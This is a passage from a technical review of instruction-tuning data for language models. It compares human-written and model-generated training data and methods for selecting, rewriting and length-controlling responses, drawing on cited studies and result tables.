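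Determining whether familiarity or consistency matters more would require two datasets that separate them. The first could combine answers from several models, all familiar to the student model but different in style. The second could come from a single model instructed to write every answer in the same unusual style. If consistency matters more, the second dataset should produce the better student, provided that both datasets cover the same questions with equally correct and detailed answers.

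Existing studies have run partial versions of this test, with mixed results. In Li and colleagues' smaller coding dataset, the human answers and GPT-3.5's rewrites had almost the same mean perplexity (1.85 and 1.84), the same spread of perplexity and the same correctness score. The rewrites were much more uniform in wording, and the student trained on them solved 3.3 percentage points more problems. This supports consistency as the explanation, although perplexity was measured with Llama 3 rather than the coding student, and the advantage disappeared with 10,000 questions. Selecting the answers with the lowest perplexity also gave slightly worse results than SCAR, which ranks answers by their consistency.

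Consistency does not easily explain other results. In the 2025 follow-up, each type of answer had a fairly uniform style, yet accuracy on one tool-use task varied from 33.9% to 45.7% depending on the type used. Uniform wording may help most when there are few examples, and differences in how well teachers match the student could explain why equally uniform teachers produce different results.

### What a fixed budget buys

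Human data costs far more than model-generated data, so Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two at equal budgets rather than equal numbers of examples. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to be helpful in conversation or to summarise Reddit posts. Each training example paired a preferred response with a rejected one. The models went through SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO on the pairs.

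The researchers estimated that a human example cost $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 45,000 examples. A synthetic example cost about one cent for conversation and two cents for summarisation. For $100, a developer could get 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic conversations. The conclusions were the same for any assumed human cost between $1.00 and $1.60 per example.

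Nearly all of the cost of the synthetic data was for labels. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations for $15.56, but using Qwen3 32B to compare each pair of responses 32 times cost $1,052.67. A developer who wanted responses only for SFT would not need those comparisons and would pay much less.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the gains levelled off. In conversation, the Olmo 3 student's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the synthetic budget reached $1,000. With the same budget increase, the share of its responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the synthetic examples came from one small model, so more of them probably added little new.

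Students trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for conversation, performed about as well as they had before training. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, HelpSteer3 produced better results than the best synthetic data for the Llama and Qwen students, but not for Olmo. In summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. The Qwen student's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples, and reached 52% only after 10,000.

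The "human" datasets differ in what people contributed:

- SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) has human-written responses. They are Reddit comments, and the preferences come from users' votes.
- HelpSteer3 has human labels. The responses are an assistant's, and trained annotators compared them under explicit guidelines.
- Anthropic HH appears to have human labels too. The study doesn't specify who wrote the responses, but the sample conversation it prints is between a person and an "AI Assistant".
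- TL;DR has human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The study doesn't specify who wrote the summaries.

HelpSteer3, the human data that caught up in conversation, thus does not have human-written responses. SHP, the only one of the four datasets whose responses are clearly human-written, made all three students worse than before training. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the noisy preferences, the forum style and the variable length of the comments. Removing repeated posts and unsuitable subjects didn't solve the problem. The study therefore gives better evidence about the price of human judgement than about the value of human writing, and a forum comment is a poor substitute for a response that someone wrote as an assistant.

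Students trained on synthetic data won more often despite producing shorter responses, so longer answers don't explain their success. In conversation, they averaged 82 tokens per response, compared with 288 for students trained on HelpSteer3 and 244 for those trained on SHP. In summarisation, they averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for students trained on TL;DR. The averages for human data probably include students that had been trained on fewer than 100 examples and still produced long, rambling responses like the base model, which averaged 372 tokens in conversation.

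The synthetic data had another advantage in the test. The researchers modelled its conversations on Anthropic HH, matched their lengths to that dataset, and took the test prompts and reference answers from it too. Student models trained on the synthetic data had therefore learned roughly the right format and length. But resemblance to the test wasn't enough by itself, because training on Anthropic HH's own examples gave worse results than training on HelpSteer3.

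The generator in this study had only 8 billion parameters. A stronger one could also change the comparison, since it might reach a higher ceiling at a higher price per example.

### A test in which human data won throughout

In their experiments for *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) always got better results from training on real data than on model-generated data. They used two existing datasets, one of questions about long stories (NarrativeQA) and one of five-sentence stories for a model to complete (ROCStories). A language model generated seven versions of each dataset, ranging from least to most varied. They trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Llama models with 1 and 8 billion.

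More variety in the generated data generally helped, but every student model did better with the real data, even when the generated stories were more varied than the originals. The researchers attribute the gap to systematic differences in content and length between the generated and real stories. For the questions, answer lengths were similar, but the generated examples covered a much narrower range.

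The measure of success largely explains why this result differs from the others. Zhu and colleagues measured the student's loss on held-out real examples, rather than checking whether answers were correct or asking a judge which it preferred. Loss rewards matching the examples' exact wording, so it favored students trained on text from the same source. This test suits a developer who wants a model to write like the people in a particular dataset, but it would penalize an assistant for giving a useful answer in different words.

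The maths and programming tests check whether the result is correct, so scores don't depend on exact wording or a judge's taste. On these tests, models trained on answers from GPT-4 and Claude mostly did better than models trained on human answers, but this is little evidence about advice, explanation or creative writing.

### Human instructions with model responses

Datasets can also combine human-written instructions with model-written responses. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took about 454,000 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. They had two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, write new responses.

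The main competitor was Magpie, a family of fully synthetic datasets. Its developers give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a user request and then answers it. The table compares the best Magpie dataset with the human instructions and Llama's responses. GPT-4 scored the students from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations.

| Student | Magpie | Human instructions, Llama responses |
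|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.47 | 6.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.61 | 7.10 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 | 6.49 |

Human instructions gave better results for three of the four students. OLMo did better with them on the first message of each conversation but much worse on the second, probably because this Magpie dataset contains conversations with several exchanges and the new dataset doesn't.

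These datasets differ in size and teacher, so Ma and colleagues also made closer comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. With Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher and 49,052 examples in each dataset, the student scored 6.20 when trained on human instructions and 5.61 when trained on Magpie. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and 200,000 examples, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. To match the sizes, the researchers picked the examples with the best responses from their larger pool, which may have increased the difference. The results still suggest that human-written instructions have some benefit that model-generated ones lack.

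The responses mattered even more than the instructions. The original conversations included replies from 25 models available in 2023. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when trained on the best of those replies and 6.82 when trained on the new responses. The experiment did not include human-written responses, so it can't show whether people could have written better ones.

Ma and colleagues then translated the instructions into Japanese and had the same two teachers respond. In English, Llama scored higher than Gemma on MT-Bench, and all four students did better when trained on Llama's responses. In Japanese, Gemma scored slightly higher than Llama (7.10 against 6.79), but its students often outscored Llama's by much more. The Qwen student, for example, scored 6.39 with Gemma's responses and 5.40 with Llama's. As with the legal summaries, the gap between the teachers' own scores was a poor predictor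 of the gap between their students' scores.

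## Selecting which responses to train on

A developer who already has a large dataset can train on part of it instead of paying for new responses. Several studies found that training on a small, well-chosen part produced a better student model than training on the whole dataset. But selection often changes the average response length, even when length is not a selection criterion, so it is hard to tell why the student improved.

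### Keeping the highest-rated responses

Chen and colleagues made AlpaGasus in 2023 by having a language model pick out the better examples in Alpaca. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, describe the procedure:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads each instruction, input and response together and grades them from 1 to 5.
2. The developer keeps the examples with a grade of at least 4.5, which are about 9,000 of the 52,000.
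3. The developer fine-tunes a base model on those examples alone.

The filter should remove wrong or empty answers and tasks that a text model can't do, such as drawing a picture, but only when GPT-3.5 detects the problem. GPT-3.5 could easily give a 4.5 to a clear answer with one wrong date, and it might give a lower score to a useful but untidy one.

### Keeping the longest responses

Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, keeping only the 1,000 longest responses in a dataset. They reasoned that long responses contain more information and are harder to memorise. In their training runs, the loss did fall more slowly on the longest responses than on random or short ones.

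In "Long Is More for Alignment", Zhao et al. (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of models trained on other data, using 1,030 instructions. It won 46.3% of the comparisons with the model trained on LIMA and lost 28.3%. It also beat models trained on all of Alpaca and on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 graded highest. Google's PaLM 2, used as a second judge, also favored the model trained on the longest responses.

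People also preferred the new student, which had a 71.0% win rate against the student trained on all of Alpaca. This result came from 425 human judgements on 100 instructions, and the judges were told to ignore length. The test did not include LIMA's student, which would have been harder to beat. The two students tested also differed in their training. The new one trained on its 1,000 examples for 15 epochs with a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the other trained for three epochs with a limit of 512.

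The length rule and the quality filter select almost entirely different examples. GPT-3.5 gave most of the 1,000 longest responses a score of 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold. Either GPT-3.5's scores are a poor measure of how useful a training example is, or win rates don't depend much on the faults it found.

Selecting by length also changes the mix of tasks. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) independently tested the same rule and examined the instructions behind the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses. About 70% of them were requests to write, generate, create or compose something. Training on this subset therefore gives the student model many examples of open-ended writing, which many test instructions also require.

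### Whether length alone explains the gain

A judge's preference for long answers could by itself explain these results, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks. In one, they compared two Llama 2 7B models, one trained on LIMA and the other on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses. LIMA's responses are more than twice as long, but the two models wrote answers of similar length on the 1,030 instructions. The model trained on the Alpaca responses still won more often.

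The lengths differ more on the later version of AlpacaEval. The table shows the average answer length in characters and win rates that are not length-controlled.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B: win rate (%) | Length | Mistral 7B: win rate (%) | Length | Llama 2 13B: win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 586 | 3.42 | 450 | 3.90 | 556 |
| 1,000 highest-rated | 2.69 | 745 | 4.91 | 502 | 4.87 | 540 |
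| LIMA | 2.74 | 1,360 | 6.76 | 1,197 | 5.64 | 1,097 |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16 | 1,810 | 7.13 | 937 | 4.80 | 1,104 |

With Llama 2 7B, the longest-response student led the LIMA student by 0.4 points, which amounts to about three of the 805 instructions, and its answers were a third longer. With Mistral, the longest-response student won more often with shorter answers, which is better evidence against a pure length effect. With Llama 2 13B, selecting the longest responses did worse than LIMA and no better than the quality filter, whose student wrote answers half as long.

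In another check, the researchers made the competing students write more by blocking the end marker until the 150th token. Answers from the Alpaca and AlpaGasus students were then about as long as those from the longest-response student, but both judges still preferred the longest-response student's answers. This shows that padding isn't enough to win the judges' preference, but a model forced to continue past its natural ending has little to add except filler.

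Asking for a different length in the prompt is a fairer test, and it worked with Mistral. When asked for several paragraphs, the full-Alpaca student averaged 197 tokens but still lost to the longest-response student, which averaged 184. The AlpaGasus student, which averaged 143 tokens, also lost to the longest-response student, which averaged 158 when told to use few words.

Zhao and colleagues also doubled the maximum answer length. The Llama 2 7B student's average answer length rose from 1,810 to 2,290 characters, but its win rate barely changed, from 3.16% to 3.11%. However, the change affects only answers that reached the old limit, and many of those were probably repetitive. The prompting test and the Mistral scores are therefore the main reasons to think the judges responded to more than length.

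### An independent test on three datasets

Shen compared the longest-response rule with two others on Alpaca, Dolly and WizardLM, a set of 70,000 ChatGPT responses to instructions that a model had made progressively harder. One of the other rules used ChatGPT's quality ratings, as AlpaGasus does. The other grouped the instructions by meaning and sampled equally from each group. GPT-4 compared each student, based on Llama 2 7B, with one trained on the whole dataset. The score is

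$$1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

so 1 means an even result and 2 means that the selected subset won every time.

| Subset | Most varied | Highest-rated | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 examples | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 examples | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| WizardLM, 6% | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Dolly, 1,000 examples | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Dolly, 3,000 examples | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

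The longest responses did best in every row, including on the human-written Dolly. Selecting by quality rating was less reliable. Training on the 1,000 highest-rated Dolly examples produced a clearly worse student model than training on the full dataset. On WizardLM, however, the 1,000 examples with the longest responses weren't enough to beat the full dataset, so Shen used 4,200.

Shen then examined 50 comparisons by hand to see whether the extra detail was useful. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well and the extra detail made the winner more helpful. In four, GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. All 50 came from the 151 comparisons that the longest-response student won against the full-Alpaca student, and none came from the 65 it lost. The check therefore supports GPT-4's reasons for choosing the longer answers, but it can't show how often added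 detail made an answer worse.

Shen also told GPT-4 not to consider length and removed "level of details" from its criteria. The new verdicts agreed with the original ones 94% of the time. That could mean that GPT-4 had no length bias, or that the changes didn't remove its bias.

### Keeping responses in a consistent style

Li and colleagues built a selection tool, SCAR, on their finding that students learn better from answers in a consistent style. SCAR is a small neural network that reads an instruction and a response and gives the pair a score. For training, the researchers collected three answers to each instruction: a human answer $y^h$, GPT-3.5's rewrite of it $y^r$, and GPT-3.5's direct answer $y^d$. The network should rank the direct answer first, the rewrite second and the human answer last. Its main loss is

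$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(a,b)} \max\left(0,\ \alpha - R(x, y^a) + R(x, y^b)\right)$$

where $R$ is the network's score and the sum covers the pairs (direct, rewrite), (rewrite, human) and (direct, human). The margin $\alpha$ is the lead that the preferred answer should have. If the margin is 1 and the scores are 2.0, 1.7 and 0.5, the direct answer leads the rewrite by only 0.3, so that pair adds 0.7 to the loss. The other two pairs have leads of more than 1 and add nothing.

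A pair counts only if both answers exceed a quality threshold:

$$\min\left(f(x, y^a),\ f(x, y^b)\right) > \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the average of GPT-3.5's ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Without this condition, the network could learn to reward wrong answers for having a regular style. The threshold made a large difference when the weak Llama 2 13B supplied the training answers, but little otherwise.

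A second, smaller loss encourages the network to represent wording and layout separately from how expected the content is. It uses the rewrites, which should resemble the direct answers in wording and the human answers in content. Once trained, SCAR scores every example in a new dataset, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring few per cent.

SCAR scores each response separately, although its name suggests that it compares responses with one another. In practice it favours responses that resemble GPT-3.5's, which makes the selected set consistent. On Dolly, keeping the top 10% reduced the standard deviation of perplexity from 65.7 to 39.6, with no loss of rated quality. On small subsets of human coding answers, the spread of perplexity rose slightly, so the method is less reliable there.

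Li and colleagues applied SCAR to the data used to train two public models, OLMo 7B (320,000 examples from many sources) and StarCoder (13,000 coding examples). OLMo 7B's score is a length-controlled win rate, and StarCoder's is the average of the shares of problems solved in one attempt and within ten.

| Examples used | OLMo 7B: win rate (%) | StarCoder 15.5B: problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
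| All | 3.86 | 37.85 |
| 10,000 | 5.37 | 39.69 |
| 5,000 | 5.64 | 40.09 |
| 2,500 | 4.08 | 40.14 |

The claim that 0.7% of the data can be enough comes from the smallest OLMo subset, which has 2,500 of the 320,000 examples (nearer 0.8%). Training on that subset scored only 0.2 points higher than training on the full dataset, and 5,000 examples did much better. Other groups had trained and released the full-data models, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

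SCAR helps less when one model wrote all the responses, because there is less variation in style for it to remove. On coding answers that all came from GPT-3.5, its lead over other selection methods was typically 1 to 3 percentage points.

### Filtering compared with a gentler training method

Ghosh and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on Alpaca data filtered with the AlpaGasus method produced a better model than full fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, according to GPT-4's ratings. But a student trained with LoRA on the unfiltered data did better than both, and adding the filter to LoRA helped only slightly more. LoRA students learn much less from their training examples, so they may also pick up fewer of the faults that the filter would have removed.

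Selection can still help with LoRA. Li and colleagues used LoRA to compare selection methods, and on open-ended instructions, training on the top 10% chosen by SCAR matched or beat training on the full dataset. The results probably differ because Alpaca comes from one teacher and one prompt, while Li and colleagues selected from responses written by many people or from several kinds of synthetic data.

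### Results under other measures

The apparent benefit of training on long responses depends on how it is measured. When PaLM 2 chose between pairs of answers, Zhao and colleagues' model trained on the longest responses beat one trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples by 72.1% to 9.9%. When GPT-4 scored each answer separately on MT-Bench, the two models averaged 3.96 and 3.74 out of 10. Both measures rely on a judge, but in pairwise comparison a small, consistent preference produces a large difference in win rates.

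Length-controlled scoring weakens the case for selecting the longest responses. In Li and colleagues' comparison, models trained on the longest responses did about as well as models trained on SCAR's selections when the data was a synthetic mix, and worse when it was Dolly. The longest responses in the synthetic mix came mainly from one of its four sources, so selecting by length also selected for a consistent style, an advantage it wouldn't have on every dataset. Models trained on the longest responses also did worse than SCAR's on coding, which is scored by running the programs, without a judge.

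Tests with answer keys give the rule more support. Shen evaluated Llama 2 7B student models on seven such tests and two long-form writing tests. The writing tests use METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference text and penalises missing content more than extra content, so it tends to favour long answers.

| Training data | Long-form writing (METEOR) | Average of seven tests (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
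| None | 13.07 | 47.37 | 45.65 |
| All of Alpaca | 18.25 | 46.19 | 44.04 |
| Random subset | 18.98 | 47.90 | 44.80 |
| Highest-rated | 19.12 | 48.11 | 44.80 |
| Longest | 21.54 | 49.90 | 45.70 |

The student trained on the longest responses had the best average on the seven tests, which a preference for long answers can't explain. Almost half of its lead over the student trained on the highest-rated responses came from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test where writing out the steps helps. On MMLU, the knowledge test, it did no better than the untuned model. Training on long responses seems to have preserved the model's knowledge without adding to it.

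In Zhao and colleagues' version of this comparison, the model trained on LIMA scored highest on tests of knowledge and reasoning, averaging 55.9%. The untuned model averaged 53.1%, and the models trained on the longest responses and on AlpaGasus data each averaged about a point more than that. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had preferred the longest-response model to the LIMA one, so the ranking depends on whether the models are evaluated by an LLM judge or by tests with an answer key.

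These tests are mostly multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether a long answer contains false statements. When asked for a five-day tour of Switzerland, the student trained on the longest responses recommended the "famous Meierihne cheese", which doesn't exist. It also placed a James Bond museum in Meiringen, where the museum is about Sherlock Holmes. The itinerary was still more detailed and better organised than the other students', so a judge that didn't check the facts could reasonably prefer it.

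Developers have also applied the length rule to reasoning data. *Select2Reason* (2025) compared training sets made from the longest, middle and shortest reasoning traces and selected the longest, a method that needs little computation. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so length may partly reflect difficulty here.

### Selecting from a million examples

Most of these experiments start from a dataset of 15,000 to 70,000 examples. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used two much larger pools in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*: OpenHermes, with a million mostly synthetic examples, and WildChat, from which they took over 440,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. They chose 10,000 examples with each of six methods and compared them with five random samples. No method reliably beat random selection across six scores for reasoning, maths, programming, knowledge and following instructions.

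They then tried selecting examples by token length. To keep the subjects varied, they first grouped the examples by meaning and selected within each group. The table compares the average scores, with the figure for random selection calculated from the five samples.

| Student and pool | Random | By length | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 53.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 53.4 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
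| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 58.1 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 59.2 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

Training on ten thousand long examples instead of ten thousand random ones raised Llama 3's score by two to three points but did not improve Qwen2's. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models gain most from long texts. Llama 3 may also have improved simply because the long examples contain many more tokens and so gave it more training. Qwen2 started from a much higher score and may have had less to gain from the extra training.

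Random selection is sometimes easier to beat. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested seven methods on pools of up to millions of examples. Four got worse as the pool grew, even though they selected the same number of examples. But a method that compares examples using the model's internal representations beat random selection by an average of two points, after accounting for the compute used for selection.

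### Selection rules that favour a length by accident

Many selection rules favour certain response lengths, even though they weren't designed to. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), different methods each chose 10,000 examples from the same pool. Responses averaged 115 tokens for SelectIT, which uses a model's own ratings and its confidence in them, and 317 for IFD, which favours responses that the instruction does little to help a model predict. The two methods therefore differ in response length as well as in selection criteria, so comparing them also compares short training responses with long ones.

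Some of these preferences result from how the scores are calculated. One method that Xia and colleagues tested ranks examples by total loss, which favours long responses because every token adds to the total.

Gradient-based selection can have the opposite problem. An example's gradient is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use gradients to find training examples that should help with a particular task:

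1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the data.
2. Calculate a compressed gradient for every training example and for a few examples of the target task.
3. Score each training example by how well its gradient agrees with the gradient of the target examples.
4. Keep the top 5%.

The obvious way to measure agreement is the dot product, which depends on size as well as direction:

$$\langle g, t \rangle = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert \cos(g, t)$$

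Here $g$ is the training example's gradient and $t$ is the target's. The size $\lVert g \rVert$ causes the trouble, because an example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. Suppose each token's gradient is a shared part $\mu$ plus independent noise with total variance $v$. For a response of $n$ tokens, the expected squared size is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

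Noise cancels out more in long responses than in short ones. If $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is 1 and $v$ is 100, a typical gradient has a size of about 3.3 for a 10-token response and 1.4 for a 100-token response. The short response would score more than twice as high even if both gradients were equally well aligned with the target. The researchers point out that tokens in real text aren't independent, but they did find that gradients shrink as responses get longer.

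They solved this by using only the cosine, which ignores size. The table shows the average length of the selected examples and the resulting score for Llama 2 7B.

| Target test | Random: length | Score | Dot product: length | Score | Cosine: length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 105.4 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 47.3 | 15.1 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 105.4 | 52.7 | 19.7 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 56.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 105.4 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 37.4 | 101.2 | 41.5 |

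Selecting by dot product produced very short examples for all three tests and did worse than random selection on two of them. When selection used the cosine instead, the length of the examples varied with the task. MMLU requires a single letter as the answer, TydiQA a short phrase from a passage, and BIG-Bench Hard a chain of reasoning. The examples selected by cosine for MMLU were still short, and they gave the best score, so a short subset isn't necessarily biased.

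*Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) selects examples that activate the same internal features of a model as the target task does. Summing the activations over all tokens gave higher scores to examples of about the same length as the target. Averaging them removed this effect and let the method choose from a wider range of lengths. With gradients, however, averaging over tokens causes the length bias. Because a correction that works for one method can cause the problem in another, developers need to check the lengths of the examples they have selected.

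### Comparing subsets of equal length

The clearest way to separate a selection rule's effect from that of length is to compare its choices with randomly chosen examples of the same length. *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for instructions but not for responses. Its method records which neurons each instruction activates strongly and chooses a subset that covers as many activation patterns as possible. Long instructions activate more neurons, and the selected instructions averaged 29 tokens, compared with 17 and 14 for two other methods.

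The researchers therefore drew a random subset of GPT4-Alpaca with the same distribution of instruction lengths as the MADS subset. Training on this random subset improved Llama 2 7B's scores by an average of 2.28% over training on the full dataset, close to half of the 5.10% improvement from the MADS subset.

Those percentages are relative to each test's starting score, so a small gain on a test with low scores becomes a large percentage. Averaging the six scores directly gives 46.8 for the MADS subset and 46.5 for the length-matched one, and each was ahead on three tests. The evidence for the selection rule is therefore much weaker than the percentages suggest.

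*ProDS* (2025) came closer to testing response length by itself. Its method selects examples that match the preferences in a target test, in this case WizardLM's, where GPT-4 favoured responses that were 7% shorter. When the researchers rebuilt their 5% subset of Alpaca with the longest responses, keeping the same spread of subjects, performance hardly changed. This suggests the choice of subjects can matter more than length, and it conflicts with the large gains that Zhao and colleagues and Shen found when selecting by length also determined the subjects.

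One proposed explanation for those gains has the same problem. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. In Alpaca, the number of active features had a correlation of 0.92 with text length. The researchers take this as support for the idea that long responses contain more to learn, but almost any text will activate more features as it gets longer, even if much of it is padding. The researchers also report that choosing the longest responses isn't always better.

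A stricter design fixes the lengths before selection starts. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing 384 maths solutions, made up of 156 of up to 4,096 tokens, another 120 of up to 8,192 and 108 longer than that. It ranks candidates by quality, then swaps examples within each length band until the total is within 2% of about 2.59 million tokens. Two selection rules that meet these quotas would give the student model nearly the same amount of text in the same mix of lengths, so any difference in the results would have to come from something other than length.

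## Rewriting responses and stating the wanted length

Filtering discards the instruction along with the faulty response, although many faults can be repaired, including most of those found in Liu and colleagues' audit of Alpaca. Rewriting keeps the instruction and replaces the response, usually with one written by a language model.

Developers can also state the wanted length in the training prompt, so that the student learns to write short or long answers on request.

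### Having a model criticise and rewrite a response

In *Reflection-Tuning* (2023), a stronger model reviews each instruction and response against set criteria, such as the complexity of the topic and the level of detail required. It then writes a new instruction and response based on its criticisms.

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler version on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses and left the instructions alone. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each instruction and response and asked for two things:

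1. An explanation of why the response is not good, covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure.
2. A better response with the same content. The prompt suggests adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words".

They trained three base models on the rewritten examples and had GPT-4 compare them with models trained on LIMA. Averaged over the three, the models trained on rewritten data won 59.9% of the comparisons and lost 20.2%.

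Those figures combine the effects of rewriting and of selecting the longest responses. The AlpacaEval results separate the two effects because they include students trained on the original versions of the same 1,000 examples. The win rates below are not length-controlled, and answer lengths are in characters.

| Student | Win rate, original (%) | Win rate, rewritten (%) | Answer length, original | Answer length, rewritten |
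|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.16 | 6.00 | 1,810 | 1,732 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.13 | 11.74 | 937 | 1,170 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.80 | 8.44 | 1,104 | 1,646 |

Llama 2 7B's win rate almost doubled while its answers became slightly shorter, so length can't explain that gain. The gain might come from formatting, since the prompt suggested bullet points and many LLM judges favour Markdown. The gains were smaller when GPT-4 scored each answer separately on MT-Bench. Mistral's score rose from 5.80 to 6.00 out of 10, still below the 6.18 it reached with LIMA.

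Rewriting also raised the average score on four tests with answer keys. Llama 2 7B averaged 56.4% after training on the rewritten examples, half a point more than after training on LIMA and 3.3 points more than without tuning. About four fifths of the gain over the untuned model came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score on MMLU, the knowledge test, hardly changed (46.6% to 46.8%).

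A rewriting prompt can introduce the bias that a developer wants to remove. Zhao and colleagues ask the model why a response is not good, without first asking whether it is good. The model could easily turn a correct one-word answer into a paragraph with bullet points. The prompt in *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024) goes further. It requests a new instruction that is hard to answer directly, and then an answer "as detailed as possible".

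Rewriting training responses can make a model's answers much longer. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 586 characters after training on all of Alpaca and 1,470 after training on the version that *Reflection-Tuning* rewrote. The win rate rose from 2.74% to 5.93%. A different rewriting prompt can shorten responses instead, as when GPT-4 rewrote LIMA's.

### What rewriting can lose or add

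Asking a model to preserve the content doesn't guarantee that it will. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 longest responses in the WizardLM data, some of which run to thousands of tokens. The student's win rate rose only from 4.09% to 5.12%, and its answers became 31% shorter. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 had trouble understanding such long texts. It may also have left out useful material, but they don't report comparing the content before and after.

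A model is especially likely to introduce errors when the prompt asks for more detail, because without sources it must rely on what it learned in training. Even rewording can cause errors. Most of Mistral 7B's rewrites of human algebra solutions did not reach the correct answer. In mathematics, developers can discard failed rewrites by checking the final answer, but advice and explanations rarely have a reference answer to check against.

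Automatic checks also miss many errors. Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, used a small model to screen 5,828 descriptions written by a larger one. According to a separate model, 8.5% of the accepted descriptions contradicted the image, and 46.5% of the rejected ones were accurate. The descriptions were first drafts, but a similar check on rewrites could fail in the same ways.

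Rewriting also replaces many people's styles with one model's. If one model rewrote all of OpenAssistant's replies, for instance, they would have much the same vocabulary and layout. This consistency may help the student model, but it is a loss if the developer chose human data for its variety.

Rewriting is most justified when the original text was never meant as an answer. *REInstruct* (2024) took responses from unlabelled text, and training on that text without rewriting it gave much worse results. The choice of rewriter also mattered. A model tuned on only a small set of examples produced less useful rewrites, perhaps because those examples had much shorter instructions than the rewriting task. Rewriting a good human answer would improve it less and could do more harm.

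### Writing a length limit into the training prompt

After rewriting, each instruction still has one response of one length. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, argue that many requests have no single correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff", the tennis player, could call for a few sentences or several pages. In the 2024 preprint, they note that the right length often depends on the setting, since a voice assistant and a laptop screen suit different lengths.

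Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), starts with 3,200 OpenAssistant prompts, each with two human-written replies that volunteers had ranked. The researchers dropped 223 pairs whose replies differed by fewer than ten words. The volunteers had preferred the longer reply in 1,894 of the remaining pairs and the shorter one in 1,083.

Every remaining pair produces two new training examples, each with a word limit in front of the original prompt. Suppose the preferred reply has 200 words and the other has 120:

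- With a limit of 210 words, both replies fit, so the 200-word reply remains the preferred one.
- With a random limit between 120 and 200 words, say 150, the 200-word reply is too long. The 120-word reply becomes the preferred one.

If the volunteers had preferred the 120-word reply, it would stay preferred under both limits. By this rule, the order should reverse in 1,894 of the 5,954 new examples, but the study reports 1,083.

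The researchers then trained models with DPO on the original and new pairs together. Either of the same two replies can be the preferred one, depending on the length limit, so the model can't succeed by always preferring the shorter one.

Yuan and colleagues built a test by adding a length limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions. The limit was the length of the shortest answer from three leading models of early 2024, and any answer over it lost automatically. The table compares LIFT with ordinary DPO on the original pairs. The last two columns give average answer lengths for prompts without a limit.

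| Student | Over the limit, DPO (%) | Over the limit, LIFT (%) | Win rate, DPO (%) | Win rate, LIFT (%) | Words without a limit, DPO | Words without a limit, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 13.6 | 211 | 220 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 15.1 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 218 | 242 |
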